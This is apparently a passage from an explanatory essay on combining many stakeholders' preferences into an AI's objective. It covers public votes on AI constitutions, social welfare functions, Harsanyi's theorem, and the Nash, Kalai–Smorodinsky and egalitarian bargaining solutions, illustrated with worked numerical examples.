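The best-known vote on an AI's values took place in 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). The sample was roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography. Participants could vote on proposed principles or add their own on Polis, an online platform for group discussion.

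According to the news site DailyAI, participants cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements, or about 34 votes per statement. Anthropic kept the statements with significant consensus and distilled them into 75 principles. It estimated that the values in these principles overlapped by about 50% with those in its own constitution. The public's principles emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more than Anthropic's did.

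Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The survey paper *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the two performed similarly overall and that the public version showed less social bias, so a public vote needn't produce a worse model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a form of majority rule, since the principles that most participants choose govern everyone else. Requiring wide agreement reduces this problem but tends to leave out the questions on which people disagree most.

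The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, used simulated votes to find common ground within a group, not to set an AI's objective. Small groups of people in Britain wrote their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted possible group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to pick one. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

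Developers have since relied more on consultation. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. In August 2025 the company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that respondents largely agreed with the Spec. The company changed the document in response to some disagreements, but decided itself which changes to make.

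In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which credits Anthropic staff, several Claude models and external reviewers. In *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) contrasts this with the 2023 experiment and proposes that the public help draft such documents directly. In the law-review version of the essay, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, he notes that the constitution ranks Anthropic's instructions above those of businesses that build on Claude, and those businesses' instructions above users'.

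Researchers continue to work on formal voting. The British research agency ARIA funds a project on using social choice to combine people's safety preferences for AI, and that project supported *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026). But in recent public consultations, the largest developers have mostly asked people for opinions and made the decisions themselves.

### How narrow the majorities can be

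A small margin would often decide a binding vote. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, September 2026) reports a survey of 1,649 American adults. Each of its ten scenarios presented a conflict between two of five values: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. Participants saw every scenario twice, with the options in reverse order the second time. The percentages count only people who made the same choice both times.

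| Conflict | Majority choice | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| Choosing a contractor: helpfulness or equity | Helpfulness | 52.2% |
| Evidence that a drug company hid trial data: safety or honesty | Honesty | 53.2% |
| Improving a drone's range and payload: safety or autonomy | Autonomy | 54.8% |
| Stopping chemotherapy: honesty or autonomy | Honesty | 61.8% |
| Satire using gender stereotypes: autonomy or equity | Autonomy | 74.4% |

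Of the ten scenarios, the satire scenario had the largest majority and the contractor scenario had the smallest. In the contractor scenario, 17.8% of participants changed their answer when the order changed, and only about 43% of the full sample consistently supported the winning side.

Deployed models can be much more one-sided than people. Where their usual choice matched the human majority's, they were often nearly unanimous. In the chemotherapy scenario, the 23 models in the main comparison chose honesty over autonomy 99.1% of the time, compared with 61.8% for people. Mitic and colleagues didn't trace this to any voting rule, but a rule that always picks the majority's answer would have the same effect.

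The survey also raises doubts about ranked ballots. Among the 504 participants who answered all ten scenarios consistently, only 22.6% made choices that fitted a single ranking of the five values, compared with the 11.7% expected by chance. Each pair of values appeared in only one scenario, and someone can sensibly put autonomy first for satire and safety first for drones, so the low figure needn't mean that people were confused. It suggests that people should vote on cases as well as on abstract principles.

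There are two reasons to be cautious about the exact percentages. The researchers recruited at least 100 participants online from each of five points on the political spectrum, which doesn't make the sample representative. They also wrote both answers to every scenario, so different wording could have turned a 52% majority into a minority.

### How power gets back into a vote

Whoever writes the options has this kind of power in any vote. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Its supporters split evenly, with 26% for each floor, and the Indian restaurant wins a vote on first choices with 48%.

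Volumetric rules have a similar weakness. In the earlier example of an agent with actions a and b, and one person who favours each, the highest-quantile policy takes each action half the time. If an engineer lists a as two separate actions that do the same thing, random policies will use a more often, and the highest-quantile policy will take a about 71% of the time, even though neither person's preferences have changed.

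Turnout also affects the result. If stakeholder 2 didn't vote, the two remaining rankings would be exact opposites. Every majority contest would be a tie, all four objectives would have 3 Borda points, and whoever had the casting vote would choose the AI's objective. In public consultations the effect is usually smaller. Mitic and colleagues found that participants who were more comfortable with technology gave slightly more weight to safety and less to autonomy, so a consultation that attracted mainly such people would shift the result a little.

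Organisers may also give a small committee the final word. Beltoft and colleagues simulated their process and found that it stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that three quarters of the committee acted in good faith. The choice of committee is therefore critical. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that whoever designs the procedure makes value-laden choices that no one has yet had a chance to authorise.

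Parties can also form coalitions. Stakeholder 1 gains 40 if the consortium switches from W to Y, while stakeholder 2 loses only 10. Stakeholder 1 could offer its support on a later decision in return for stakeholder 2's vote, and Y would then beat W by two to one. Such a trade lets strength of preference affect the result even though the ballots don't record it. But it helps only parties with something to offer, so bargaining power matters again.

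The outcome can also depend on what happens if a vote fails. Suppose the consortium already runs its AI on X and needs unanimity to change it. Stakeholder 1 gets 100 from X and would block every alternative, even though the other two stakeholders prefer all of them to X. A voting rule doesn't take a disagreement point as an input, but the default that stays in place when a vote fails can serve as one. For a commercial chatbot, the default is usually the developer's existing text. A party that can leave and build its own AI has a different fallback, and may refuse to accept the result of a vote it loses.

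## Choosing by a sum or another welfare function

A welfare function scores each objective using the stakeholders' utilities, so unlike the majority vote that favoured W, it can account for how little W gives stakeholder 1.

### Three ways to score an objective

The utilitarian sum adds up everyone's utilities:

u_1 + u_2 + … + u_n

Leximin ranks one objective above another if the lowest utility it gives any party is higher. If the two tie, it compares their second-lowest utilities, and so on. Moulin (2002), in *Cardinal Welfarism*, gives the example of five people and a lifeboat that can't hold them all, where a place on board is worth 10 and swimming is worth 1. At least two people have to swim whether the boat takes two or three, so the two lowest utilities are 1 in both cases. Leximin ranks taking three higher because the third-lowest utility is then 10 instead of 1.

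The Nash welfare function multiplies the utilities:

u_1 × u_2 × … × u_n

Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, proved that it meets several criteria of rationality for a social choice.

| Objective | Sum | Lowest utility | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| W | 155 | 20 | 91,000 |
| X | 185 | 40 | 180,000 |
| Y | 180 | 60 | 216,000 |
| Z | 168 | 15 | 82,650 |

The sum picks X, while leximin and the product pick Y. If the consortium moved from Y to X, stakeholder 1 would gain 40 and the other two would lose 15 and 20, so the sum would rise by 5. The change in the product depends on the proportional change in each stakeholder's utility. Stakeholder 1's utility would rise by two thirds, but the others' would fall by a quarter and a third, so the product would fall by a sixth.

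Moulin compares the formulas using the example of a shared radio with five stations. Each listener likes exactly one station and gets a utility of 1 when it is on and 0 otherwise. Maximizing the sum of utilities means playing the most popular station all the time. Leximin gives each station a fifth of the time, however few fans it has. Maximizing the product gives each station time in proportion to its number of fans, so a station that 60% of the listeners like plays 60% of the time.

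Moulin finds the proportional split appealing for music. But if the five stations were five sinking boats and rescuers could reach only one, he would maximize the sum of utilities by sending them to the fullest boat. If the listeners were away from home and each station carried news from a different town, he thinks equal time would make a lot of sense. His choice of formula therefore depends on what the utilities measure, so a developer would have to settle that before choosing a formula for an AI.

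In many cases, choosing by the sum or by the product leads to the same proposal. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) generated problems in which three equal groups face three proposals, with outcomes drawn at random between 1 and 101. The two rules' choices differed in about 17% of these problems. When outcomes could only be 1, 51 or 101, the rules picked different proposals in 162 of 19,657 problems (0.8%).

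### The family that links the three formulas

Moulin derives all three formulas from a few conditions. The first is that a party who gets the same utility from two outcomes should not affect how those outcomes rank against each other. For a continuous ranking, this means the score must be a sum of terms g(u_i) for some increasing function g. The second is that multiplying everybody's utilities by the same positive number should not change the ranking, so g must be a power or the logarithm.

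The third condition, the Pigou–Dalton principle, is that the score must not fall when utility moves from a better-off party to a worse-off one, so that the gap between them shrinks and the total stays the same. This rules out powers above 1. Squaring, for example, scores an outcome of 100 and 0 at 10,000, but an outcome of 50 and 50 at only 5,000.

What remains is a family with a single parameter, p:

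- Σ u_i^p, for p above 0 and up to 1
- Σ log u_i, for p = 0
- −Σ u_i^p, for p below 0

At p = 1 this is the utilitarian sum. At p = 0 it ranks outcomes the same way as the Nash welfare function, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. As p falls towards minus infinity, the ranking approaches leximin. In the consortium, X wins when p is between about 0.7 and 1, and Y wins at every lower value.

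*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses this family of welfare functions to decide whose preferences a developer should pay to learn. An AI simulator predicts how each person would compare pairs of responses, and the developer can afford human labels for only some of the pairs. A person's "utility" here is how accurately the training labels reflect their preferences. The developer can also give some people extra weight.

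Ding and colleagues prove that if a single allocation is best for the worst-represented person, then once p is low enough, that allocation wins whatever these weights are. A developer who promises one group extra influence and the worst-off very strong protection may therefore be unable to deliver the extra influence.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the adding for granted. They credit Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for it. His 1955 theorem, from *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, rests on three assumptions:

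- Each person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, so each person ranks lotteries by their average utility.
- The group's preferences obey the same axioms.
- If everybody is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent too.

The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant:

U = c + λ_1·u_1 + λ_2·u_2 + … + λ_n·u_n

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, note that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake and give a short proof of their own. Suppose everyone's utility for an outcome d equals their utility for a plus their utility for b minus their utility for c. Everyone is then indifferent between a coin toss over a and b and a coin toss over c and d. The group must be indifferent as well, so its own utility for d has to equal U(a) + U(b) − U(c). Every such relation that holds for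 all the members' utilities must also hold for the group's, and it always does when the group's utility is a weighted sum of theirs.

When outcomes are uncertain, formulas other than a sum can lead an AI to choose an option that everyone likes less. Suppose an AI serves two people, and option A gives each of them 50. Option B is a coin toss that gives one of them 110 and the other 10. Each person expects 60 from B, so both prefer it. But an AI that maximises the expected product would choose A, because A's product is 2,500 and B's is 1,100 however the coin lands.

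The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI built to serve everyone. (CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) It argues that the AI should put everyone's utilities on a common scale and add them, because any other method could lead to a choice that is bad for everybody.

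That conclusion assumes that the AI itself obeys the expected-utility axioms. An AI could instead calculate each person's expected utility first and then multiply the results. B would score 60 × 60 = 3,600 and A would score 2,500, so the AI would choose B, which both people prefer. However, its preferences would no longer satisfy the axioms.

Even someone who accepts all of Harsanyi's assumptions still has to find the weights. If the group must also favour any change that helps somebody and hurts nobody, the weights have to be positive. In the consortium, positive weights can make any of the four objectives win:

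| Weights on stakeholders 1, 2 and 3 | W | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 155 | 185 | 180 | 168 | X |
| 0.8, 1, 1 | 151 | 165 | 168 | 165 | Y |
| 1, 4, 1 | 365 | 320 | 360 | 342 | W |
| 1, 1, 2 | 220 | 225 | 240 | 263 | Z |

Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights. He imagined someone choosing for society with an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position. If rational, this person would pick the outcome with the highest average utility. But they would first have to judge whether it is better to be stakeholder 1 under X or stakeholder 3 under Z, and the theorem had avoided such comparisons between people.

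Sen raised a different objection. Harsanyi's theorem shows that the group's preferences can be written as a weighted sum of numbers that represent people's choices between lotteries, but those numbers may not measure well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) replied with a theorem about an observer who already ranks outcomes by total well-being. If the observer extends that ranking to lotteries and keeps to Harsanyi's conditions, the well-being functions must also represent people's choices between lotteries. Anyone else who accepts the conditions, utilitarian or not, must then use a weighted sum of the same functions.

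Harsanyi's framework also takes the probabilities as given. Mongin and Pivato (2018) stress that his results don't extend well to people who form their own beliefs about the odds. Suppose releasing a model would give party 1 a gain of 10 and party 2 a loss of 20 if most users turn out to be doctors, and the reverse if most turn out to be lawyers. Party 1 is 90% sure of doctors and party 2 is 90% sure of lawyers. Each expects to gain 7, so both favour release, yet together they lose 10 in either case. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) gives conditions under which the group should average its members' beliefs and then add up their utilities, rescaled to the same range. Here the averaged beliefs give each outcome a 50% chance, so both parties would expect to lose 5 and the group would not release the model.

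### Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1

Relative utilitarianism adds up utilities after rescaling each party's to run from 0 to 1, as the consortium did earlier. This supplies the weights Harsanyi left unspecified, because each party's weight is 1 divided by the difference in utility between its best and worst options. A point of utility therefore counts 3.4 times as much for stakeholder 2 as for stakeholder 1. Rescaling alone changes the winner from X to Z, which narrowly beats W.

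The result also depends on which options are listed. If the consortium dropped X, which placed last, W would win. If somebody instead proposed a fifth objective, V, worth 15, 45 and 0 to the three stakeholders, Y would win, even though all three prefer W to V.

| Menu | W | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| W, X, Y, Z | 1.51 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 1.52 | Z |
| X removed | 1.25 | – | 1.17 | 1.00 | W |
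| V added | 1.74 | 1.42 | 1.76 | 1.52 | Y |

V has this effect because it stretches stakeholder 3's scale from 55 points to 95, so its preference for Z counts for less. Anyone who can add an option with no chance of winning can therefore reduce another party's weight. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that Arrow had already seen this weakness, and proposes a measure that sets the scale using only Pareto-efficient outcomes. Under that measure, adding V would make no difference, although removing X still would.

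### Two ways to relax Arrow's conditions

Peitler and Schlag start from Arrow's theorem and arrive at relative utilitarianism. They require the group's preferences to obey the expected-utility axioms, respect unanimous preferences and treat all parties alike. They then separate two restrictions in Arrow's work. Under the first, the group's evaluation of a menu can't depend on how people feel about options outside it. Under the second, which they think Arrow assumed without stating it, removing an option from the menu can't change how the group compares the rest. No rule satisfies all of these conditions.

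They argue against the first restriction with David Pearce's example of five kindergarten children. Four of them prefer x to y because x gives them 1,001 toys and y gives them 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness that y would cure. A planner who looked only at who prefers x to y would side with the four. The planner can see how little the four have at stake by asking about other possible outcomes, such as the death of one of them.

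They argue against the second restriction with an example from Sen. A polite guest may refuse the last apple in a bowl but take one if there are two, so adding an option can reasonably change how the others compare.

They relax each restriction only where an option's absence would matter. An option is "comparable" to a set of others if every party considers some lottery over those others equally good. Y is comparable to the other three objectives because each stakeholder ranks at least one of them above it and at least one below it. X is not, because stakeholder 1 prefers it to all the others.

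Peitler and Schlag prove that if the group's preferences must stay the same only when comparable options are removed, the rule has to rescale each party's utilities from 0 to 1 on the menu and add them up. If they instead keep full menu independence and let preferences over non-comparable options outside the menu count, the rule has to rescale over every possible option, available or not. Both proofs assume at least 2n + 4 possible options for n parties, which is ten for the consortium.

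The argument for equal weights uses a menu in which each option is best for one party and worst for everyone else. A rule that treats parties alike must rank these options equally. When everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1, a weighted sum does this only if the weights are equal.

Peitler and Schlag recommend rescaling over the options on the menu in a bargain, and over all possible options when policymakers face a series of decisions. They warn that a planner who could choose the context freely could justify almost anything. Rescaling over all possible options would protect the consortium from reversals when somebody adds or drops an objective. But a developer would first have to decide what counts as a possible objective for an AI, and the most extreme objectives on that list would determine everyone's weight.

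### Why bargaining solutions break the expected-utility axioms

Peitler and Schlag also prove that no preferences obeying the expected-utility axioms can produce the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Suppose two laboratories want the only free day on a computing cluster. The day is worth 1 to whichever gets it, and each gets 0 if they can't agree. They can give it to laboratory A, give it to laboratory B or toss a coin.

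The coin toss gives each laboratory an expected utility of 0.5, for a product of 0.25. Giving the day outright to either one yields a product of 0. The toss is therefore the Nash solution. It is also the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because it gives both laboratories the same fraction of their largest possible gain. An arbitrator whose preferences matched either solution would have to prefer the toss to both outright awards. An arbitrator who maximizes expected utility can't have this preference, because the toss is worth the average of the two awards, and an average can't be higher than both.

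As Peitler and Schlag acknowledge, economists have known this for decades. It applies to any rule that requires equal expected treatment of parties in identical positions.

A defender of bargaining can reply that fairness sometimes requires randomising, an objection Peter Diamond made to Harsanyi in 1967. Simply giving the day to A or to B would be arbitrary, but a toss gives both a fair chance. On this view the arbitrator is right to prefer the toss, and the axiom is wrong for groups even if it is right for individuals. Harsanyi answered in 1975 that people who decide for society are not exempt from the rules of rational choice.

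Under Diamond's position, an arbitrator that considers only what can still happen should keep tossing the coin forever. If the coin comes up for A, the arbitrator again faces a choice between giving A the day and tossing a coin, so it should toss again. To stop, it has to count the first toss as having settled the matter. That is easy for one day of computing time, but harder for an AI agent that makes thousands of connected decisions, since the agent would have to keep track of which chances each party has already had.

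The consortium could ignore this problem if it only had to pick one of four fixed objectives, because the product ranks them consistently. But the trained AI will act under uncertainty, so it has to rank lotteries. One compromise is to bargain once and use the result to set weights for a sum that the AI then maximises. Where the parties can agree on lotteries, the Nash solution also maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, in which each party's weight is 1 divided by its gain at that solution. The AI could keep those weights fixed, maximise the sum from then on and obey the axioms. In the laboratory case the weights would be equal, so the AI would be indifferent between the toss and an outright award, and the parties would have to make it promise to toss.

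Peitler and Schlag prefer to replace the bargaining solutions with their menu-based rule. It considers only outcomes that leave every party at least as well off as without an agreement, and picks the one that maximises

Σ (u_i − d_i) / (m_i − d_i)

where d_i is party i's disagreement utility and m_i is the most it gets from any of these outcomes. With every fallback at 0, Y wins in the consortium with 2.09, ahead of X with 2.06. Z won when the menu held only the four objectives. Failure to agree is now on the menu too, and like V it changes the scales by adding an outcome that nobody wants.

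### The Nash product with a common zero

The Nash welfare function and the Nash bargaining solution both multiply people's gains in utility, but they measure those gains from different starting points. Nakamura and Kaneko measure everyone's utility from an "origin", a state that is among the worst for every member of society. The bargaining solution measures each party's gain from what that party would get without an agreement. When the two points coincide, as they do in the consortium if everyone's fallback is 0, both methods pick the same outcome.

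The bargaining solution and the welfare function can diverge once a party has a good alternative. Suppose stakeholder 3 could get 50 by building its own model, and the consortium counts that as its disagreement utility. Y's product becomes 60 × 60 × 10 in the bargaining solution but remains 60 × 60 × 60 in the welfare function. Someone who wants the product to protect parties with little, but doesn't want to reward those who would do well alone, can therefore use the welfare function. But stakeholder 3 then has no reason to stay if the result is worth less than 50 to it, so the group may need a separate participation constraint.

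Somebody still has to choose the zero of each stakeholder's utility scale, and the product is sensitive to that choice. Adding 100 to all of stakeholder 1's utilities leaves X with the largest sum, but the best option changes from Y to Z under the product and from Y to W under leximin. Moulin considers placing a public facility on a street, where each resident's disutility is the distance to it. The natural zero is a facility at the resident's own door, which makes every other utility negative and the product useless. Moulin describes two reasonable ways to reset the zero, and the best location under the product depends heavily on which one the planner uses.

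Moving the zero by the same amount for everybody can also change which option has the larger product. A consortium that measured utility from the failure of its project would choose Y. If it measured from a much worse state, such as a catastrophe, and every utility in the table rose by 150 as a result, it would choose X, which would have a product of 9,262,500 against 9,261,000 for Y. Lowering the origin shrinks the proportional differences between the parties, so the product follows the sum more closely.

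## Computing the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky agreements

A bargaining solution measures each party's utility from that party's own fallback, so the parties don't need a common zero. For the three members of the consortium, the fallback is still 0.

### Two formulas and one winner

Again, d_i is party i's disagreement utility and m_i, its ideal, is the most it can get while no other party falls below its own fallback. The Nash solution is the outcome that maximises the product of gains:

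(u_1 − d_1) × (u_2 − d_2) × … × (u_n − d_n)

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution looks at the fraction of its largest possible gain that each party receives:

(u_i − d_i) / (m_i − d_i)

With two parties and lotteries, the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement is the efficient outcome that gives both parties the same fraction of their largest possible gains. With more parties or a short list of options, there may be no efficient outcome with equal fractions, so the usual version picks the outcome whose smallest fraction is as large as possible.

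Both rules consider only options that give every party at least its disagreement utility. The Nash agreement is the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over their disagreement utilities. For Kalai–Smorodinsky, each party's ideal is the highest utility it gets from any of these options, and its gain from an option is expressed as a fraction of its gain at that ideal. The agreement is the option whose smallest fraction is largest. If two options tie, the one with the larger second-smallest fraction wins.

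None of the consortium's objectives falls below the fallback of 0, and the three ideals are 100, 70 and 95.

| Objective | Product of gains | Stakeholder 1's fraction | Stakeholder 2's fraction | Stakeholder 3's fraction | Smallest fraction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| W | 91,000 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| X | 180,000 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Y | 216,000 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
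| Z | 82,650 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

Both solutions pick Y, but only because the consortium can't use lotteries. If it could, the Nash solution would be Y with a probability of about 86% and X otherwise, which raises the product slightly, to about 217,300. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would drop Y and pick X with a probability of about 59% and Z otherwise, which gives every stakeholder at least 66% of its ideal in expectation. The product for that lottery is only about 205,000, mainly because stakeholder 2 would expect 50 from it instead of 60.

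An AI agent may have far too many policies to list, but if the feasible set is convex, a computer can find the Nash solution by maximising the sum of the logarithms of the gains. This sum has a single peak, so hill climbing will find it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution takes more steps. The computer first runs a separate optimisation to find each party's ideal gain, then searches for the largest fraction of those gains that it can guarantee to everyone at once.

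### What the axioms demand

Each formula follows from a short list of axioms. Nash proved his result, and Kalai and Smorodinsky theirs, for two parties who can agree on lotteries. Both lists include Pareto efficiency, scale invariance and symmetry, which gives the parties equal utilities if their positions are interchangeable.

Many rules satisfy all three, so each proof needs a fourth axiom. Nash's was independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that if the parties would choose an outcome from a set, they must also choose it from any subset that contains it, provided the disagreement point stays the same. Nash argued that two rational people who consider an outcome fair should be willing to promise not to pursue certain others, so ruling those out should not change their choice.

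Nash's proof starts by setting both disagreement utilities to 0 and rescaling both parties' utilities so that the outcome with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible outcome can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of it with (1, 1) would give a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set in which no total exceeds 2. In that larger set, symmetry requires equal utilities and efficiency requires a total of 2, so the agreement must be (1, 1). By independence, (1, 1) must also be the agreement in the original set.

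Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with individual monotonicity. Suppose the feasible set grows, but party 1's ideal stays the same. For every utility that party 1 might get, party 2 can now get at least as much as before. Individual monotonicity then requires that party 2 not end up with less.

The consortium example shows what giving up independence means. Suppose someone proposes a fifth objective, worth 150 to stakeholder 1 and 5 to each of the others. Its product is only 3,750, so the Nash solution is still Y. But stakeholder 1's ideal rises from 100 to 150, which lowers Y's smallest fraction to 0.40. X's smallest fraction is still 0.42, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from Y to X, even though every stakeholder values X and Y the same as before.

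The others would hardly have considered the fifth objective, and stakeholder 1 could have proposed it just to win a larger concession from them. This weakens the defence that stakeholder 1 deserves the concession because it now gives up more by accepting Y. A developer who uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution therefore has to control which options count towards a party's ideal.

### How far apart the two agreements can be

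Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, uses the example of a country negotiating to join the European Union. The two sides must agree on the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on imports from the EU during accession. If they fail to agree, accession ends and both get 0. In one version, the EU's utility is x = 1 − t and the candidate's is y = √t, so the efficient agreements lie on the curve

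y = √(1 − x)

The square root makes the candidate risk-averse. It values a guaranteed tariff of 0.25 as much as a coin toss between 0 and 1.

The Nash solution maximises x√(1 − x). Squaring this gives x² − x³, whose slope is zero when 2x = 3x², so x = 2/3. The utilities are (0.667, 0.577) and the tariff is 1/3.

Both ideals are 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has x = y. That means x² + x − 1 = 0, which gives each side about 0.618 and sets the tariff at about 0.382.

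If the candidate were indifferent to risk, with a utility of t, both solutions would set the tariff at 1/2. Its caution therefore lowers the tariff under both solutions, but more under Nash. Kıbrıs notes that, in general, a party does better under the Nash solution when its opponent becomes more averse to risk. This may give a cautious party a reason to hide its caution.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) compares the two solutions on the same curve but wrongly states that Kalai–Smorodinsky is not scale invariant. Doubling the candidate's utilities shows that it is. The curve becomes y = 2√(1 − x) and the candidate's ideal becomes 2, so equal fractions require x = y/2. This reduces to x = √(1 − x), as before, and gives the same tariff. Replacing t with √t does change the tariff, but it also changes how the candidate ranks lotteries, so it is not a change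 of unit.

Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, calculated how far apart the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can be when every two-party problem is rescaled so that both fallbacks are 0 and both ideals are 1. The largest distance is about 0.37, which occurs when the feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.5, 1) and (0, 1). Nash then picks the corner at (0.5, 1), while Kalai–Smorodinsky gives each party 2/3.

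Party 2 has a strong position in this example because it can get its ideal payoff while party 1 still gets half of its own. Steinerberger finds that Kalai–Smorodinsky gives this advantage no weight and that Nash perhaps gives it too much. On the same scale, maximising the sum can lead to an outcome about 0.71 away from either solution. In the extreme case, it gives one party everything and the other almost nothing, while both bargaining solutions give each about half. Choosing between a sum and a bargaining solution can therefore matter more than choosing between the two bargaining solutions.

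### When a better AI leaves someone worse off

When an AI becomes more capable, the feasible set grows, because the AI can do things for its stakeholders that it couldn't do before. The Nash solution can leave one party worse off even when the improvement expands both parties' options.

Suppose two firms share a model, and each has a fallback of 0. The feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), and both solutions give each firm 0.75. An upgrade then replaces the corner at (0.75, 0.75) with one at (1, 0.7). The old agreement is still feasible, and firm 2 could now get 0.775 while firm 1 keeps 0.75.

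The efficient outcomes now lie on the line y = 1 − 0.3x. Along this line the product x(1 − 0.3x) rises until x = 1, so the Nash solution is (1, 0.7). Firm 2 gets 0.7, down from 0.75, although its options have grown. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution sets x = y, so x = 1 − 0.3x and each firm gets about 0.77.

| | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.75) |
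| After the upgrade | (1, 0.7) | (0.77, 0.77) |

Under the Nash solution, firm 2 loses about 7% because firm 1's gain of a third outweighs that loss. If the firms can pay each other, firm 1 may be able to compensate firm 2. Otherwise firm 2 has a reason to oppose the upgrade, perhaps by withholding data or computing power, even though some of the new agreements would benefit both firms. An AI's objective may have to last through many upgrades, so a rule that gives a stakeholder reason to oppose improvements creates a practical problem and may also be unfair.

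The same problem can affect groups of people served by one predictive model. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) treat such groups as bargainers in *Maximin Relative Improvement*. They prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution partly because, under the Nash solution, a more expressive model may harm some groups.

But Kalai–Smorodinsky's monotonicity axiom protects a party only if the other party's ideal stays the same. Suppose a different upgrade leaves (0.75, 0.75) in place and moves firm 1's best corner from (1, 0) to (2, 0). Firm 1's ideal doubles, so giving both firms the same fraction of their ideals now means giving firm 1 twice as much as firm 2. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution becomes about (1.09, 0.55), which is even worse for firm 2 than the Nash solution of (1, 0.6). New capabilities often help one user far more than another, so such upgrades may well be common.

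### Equal gains

The economist Ehud Kalai studied a rule in 1977 that would protect firm 2 from both upgrades. The egalitarian solution gives every party the same gain over its disagreement utility, and makes that gain as large as possible. In the form used for a list of options, it maximises the smallest gain:

min (u_i − d_i)

The egalitarian solution gives each firm about 0.77 after the first upgrade and leaves both at 0.75 after the second. If the parties can always turn down utility they don't want, enlarging the feasible set can never reduce the largest equal gain. In the consortium, the egalitarian solution picks Y, where the smallest gain is 60.

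This protection depends on comparing gains between parties, so the egalitarian solution is not scale invariant. In the tariff negotiation it matches Kalai–Smorodinsky at first, because both ideals are 1. Doubling the candidate's utilities only changes their unit, but equal gains then require x = 2√(1 − x), and the tariff falls by more than half, from about 0.38 to 0.17.

Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes a divide in bargaining theory over whether units of utility have meaning. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions treat them as "meaningless numbers", while the egalitarian solution and the utilitarian sum treat them as measuring something concrete, such as willingness to pay. If a developer can defend a common unit, requiring equal gains ensures that improvements don't hurt anyone. Without a defensible common unit, what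 counts as an equal gain would depend on the arbitrary scale used to record each stakeholder's utility.

Han and colleagues give a real example of incomparable gains. They used American census data to predict people's incomes from their age, and their fallback was a model that predicts the average income for everyone. In North Dakota, age could improve predictions about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Equal absolute improvements would therefore give white workers nearly all of their possible improvement but non-white workers only a small part of theirs. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gave each group 57% of its possible improvement.

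They also tested a rule that minimises the largest shortfall from any group's ideal. It gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement but made predictions for white workers worse than the fallback. Across 400 combinations of state, group and predictive feature, the two groups had similar room for improvement in only 27%. The choice of scale therefore matters in practice, though most stakeholders have much broader goals for an AI than accuracy.

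### Three or more parties

Unlike the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can require waste when there are three parties. Suppose the two laboratories that want the only free day on a computing cluster are joined by a hospital, which will receive the results whichever laboratory uses the day. Each party's ideal is 1 and its fallback is 0. A fair coin toss gives the laboratories 0.5 each and the hospital 1. Giving all three the same fraction of their ideal would require withholding half of the hospital's benefit, which would help nobody.

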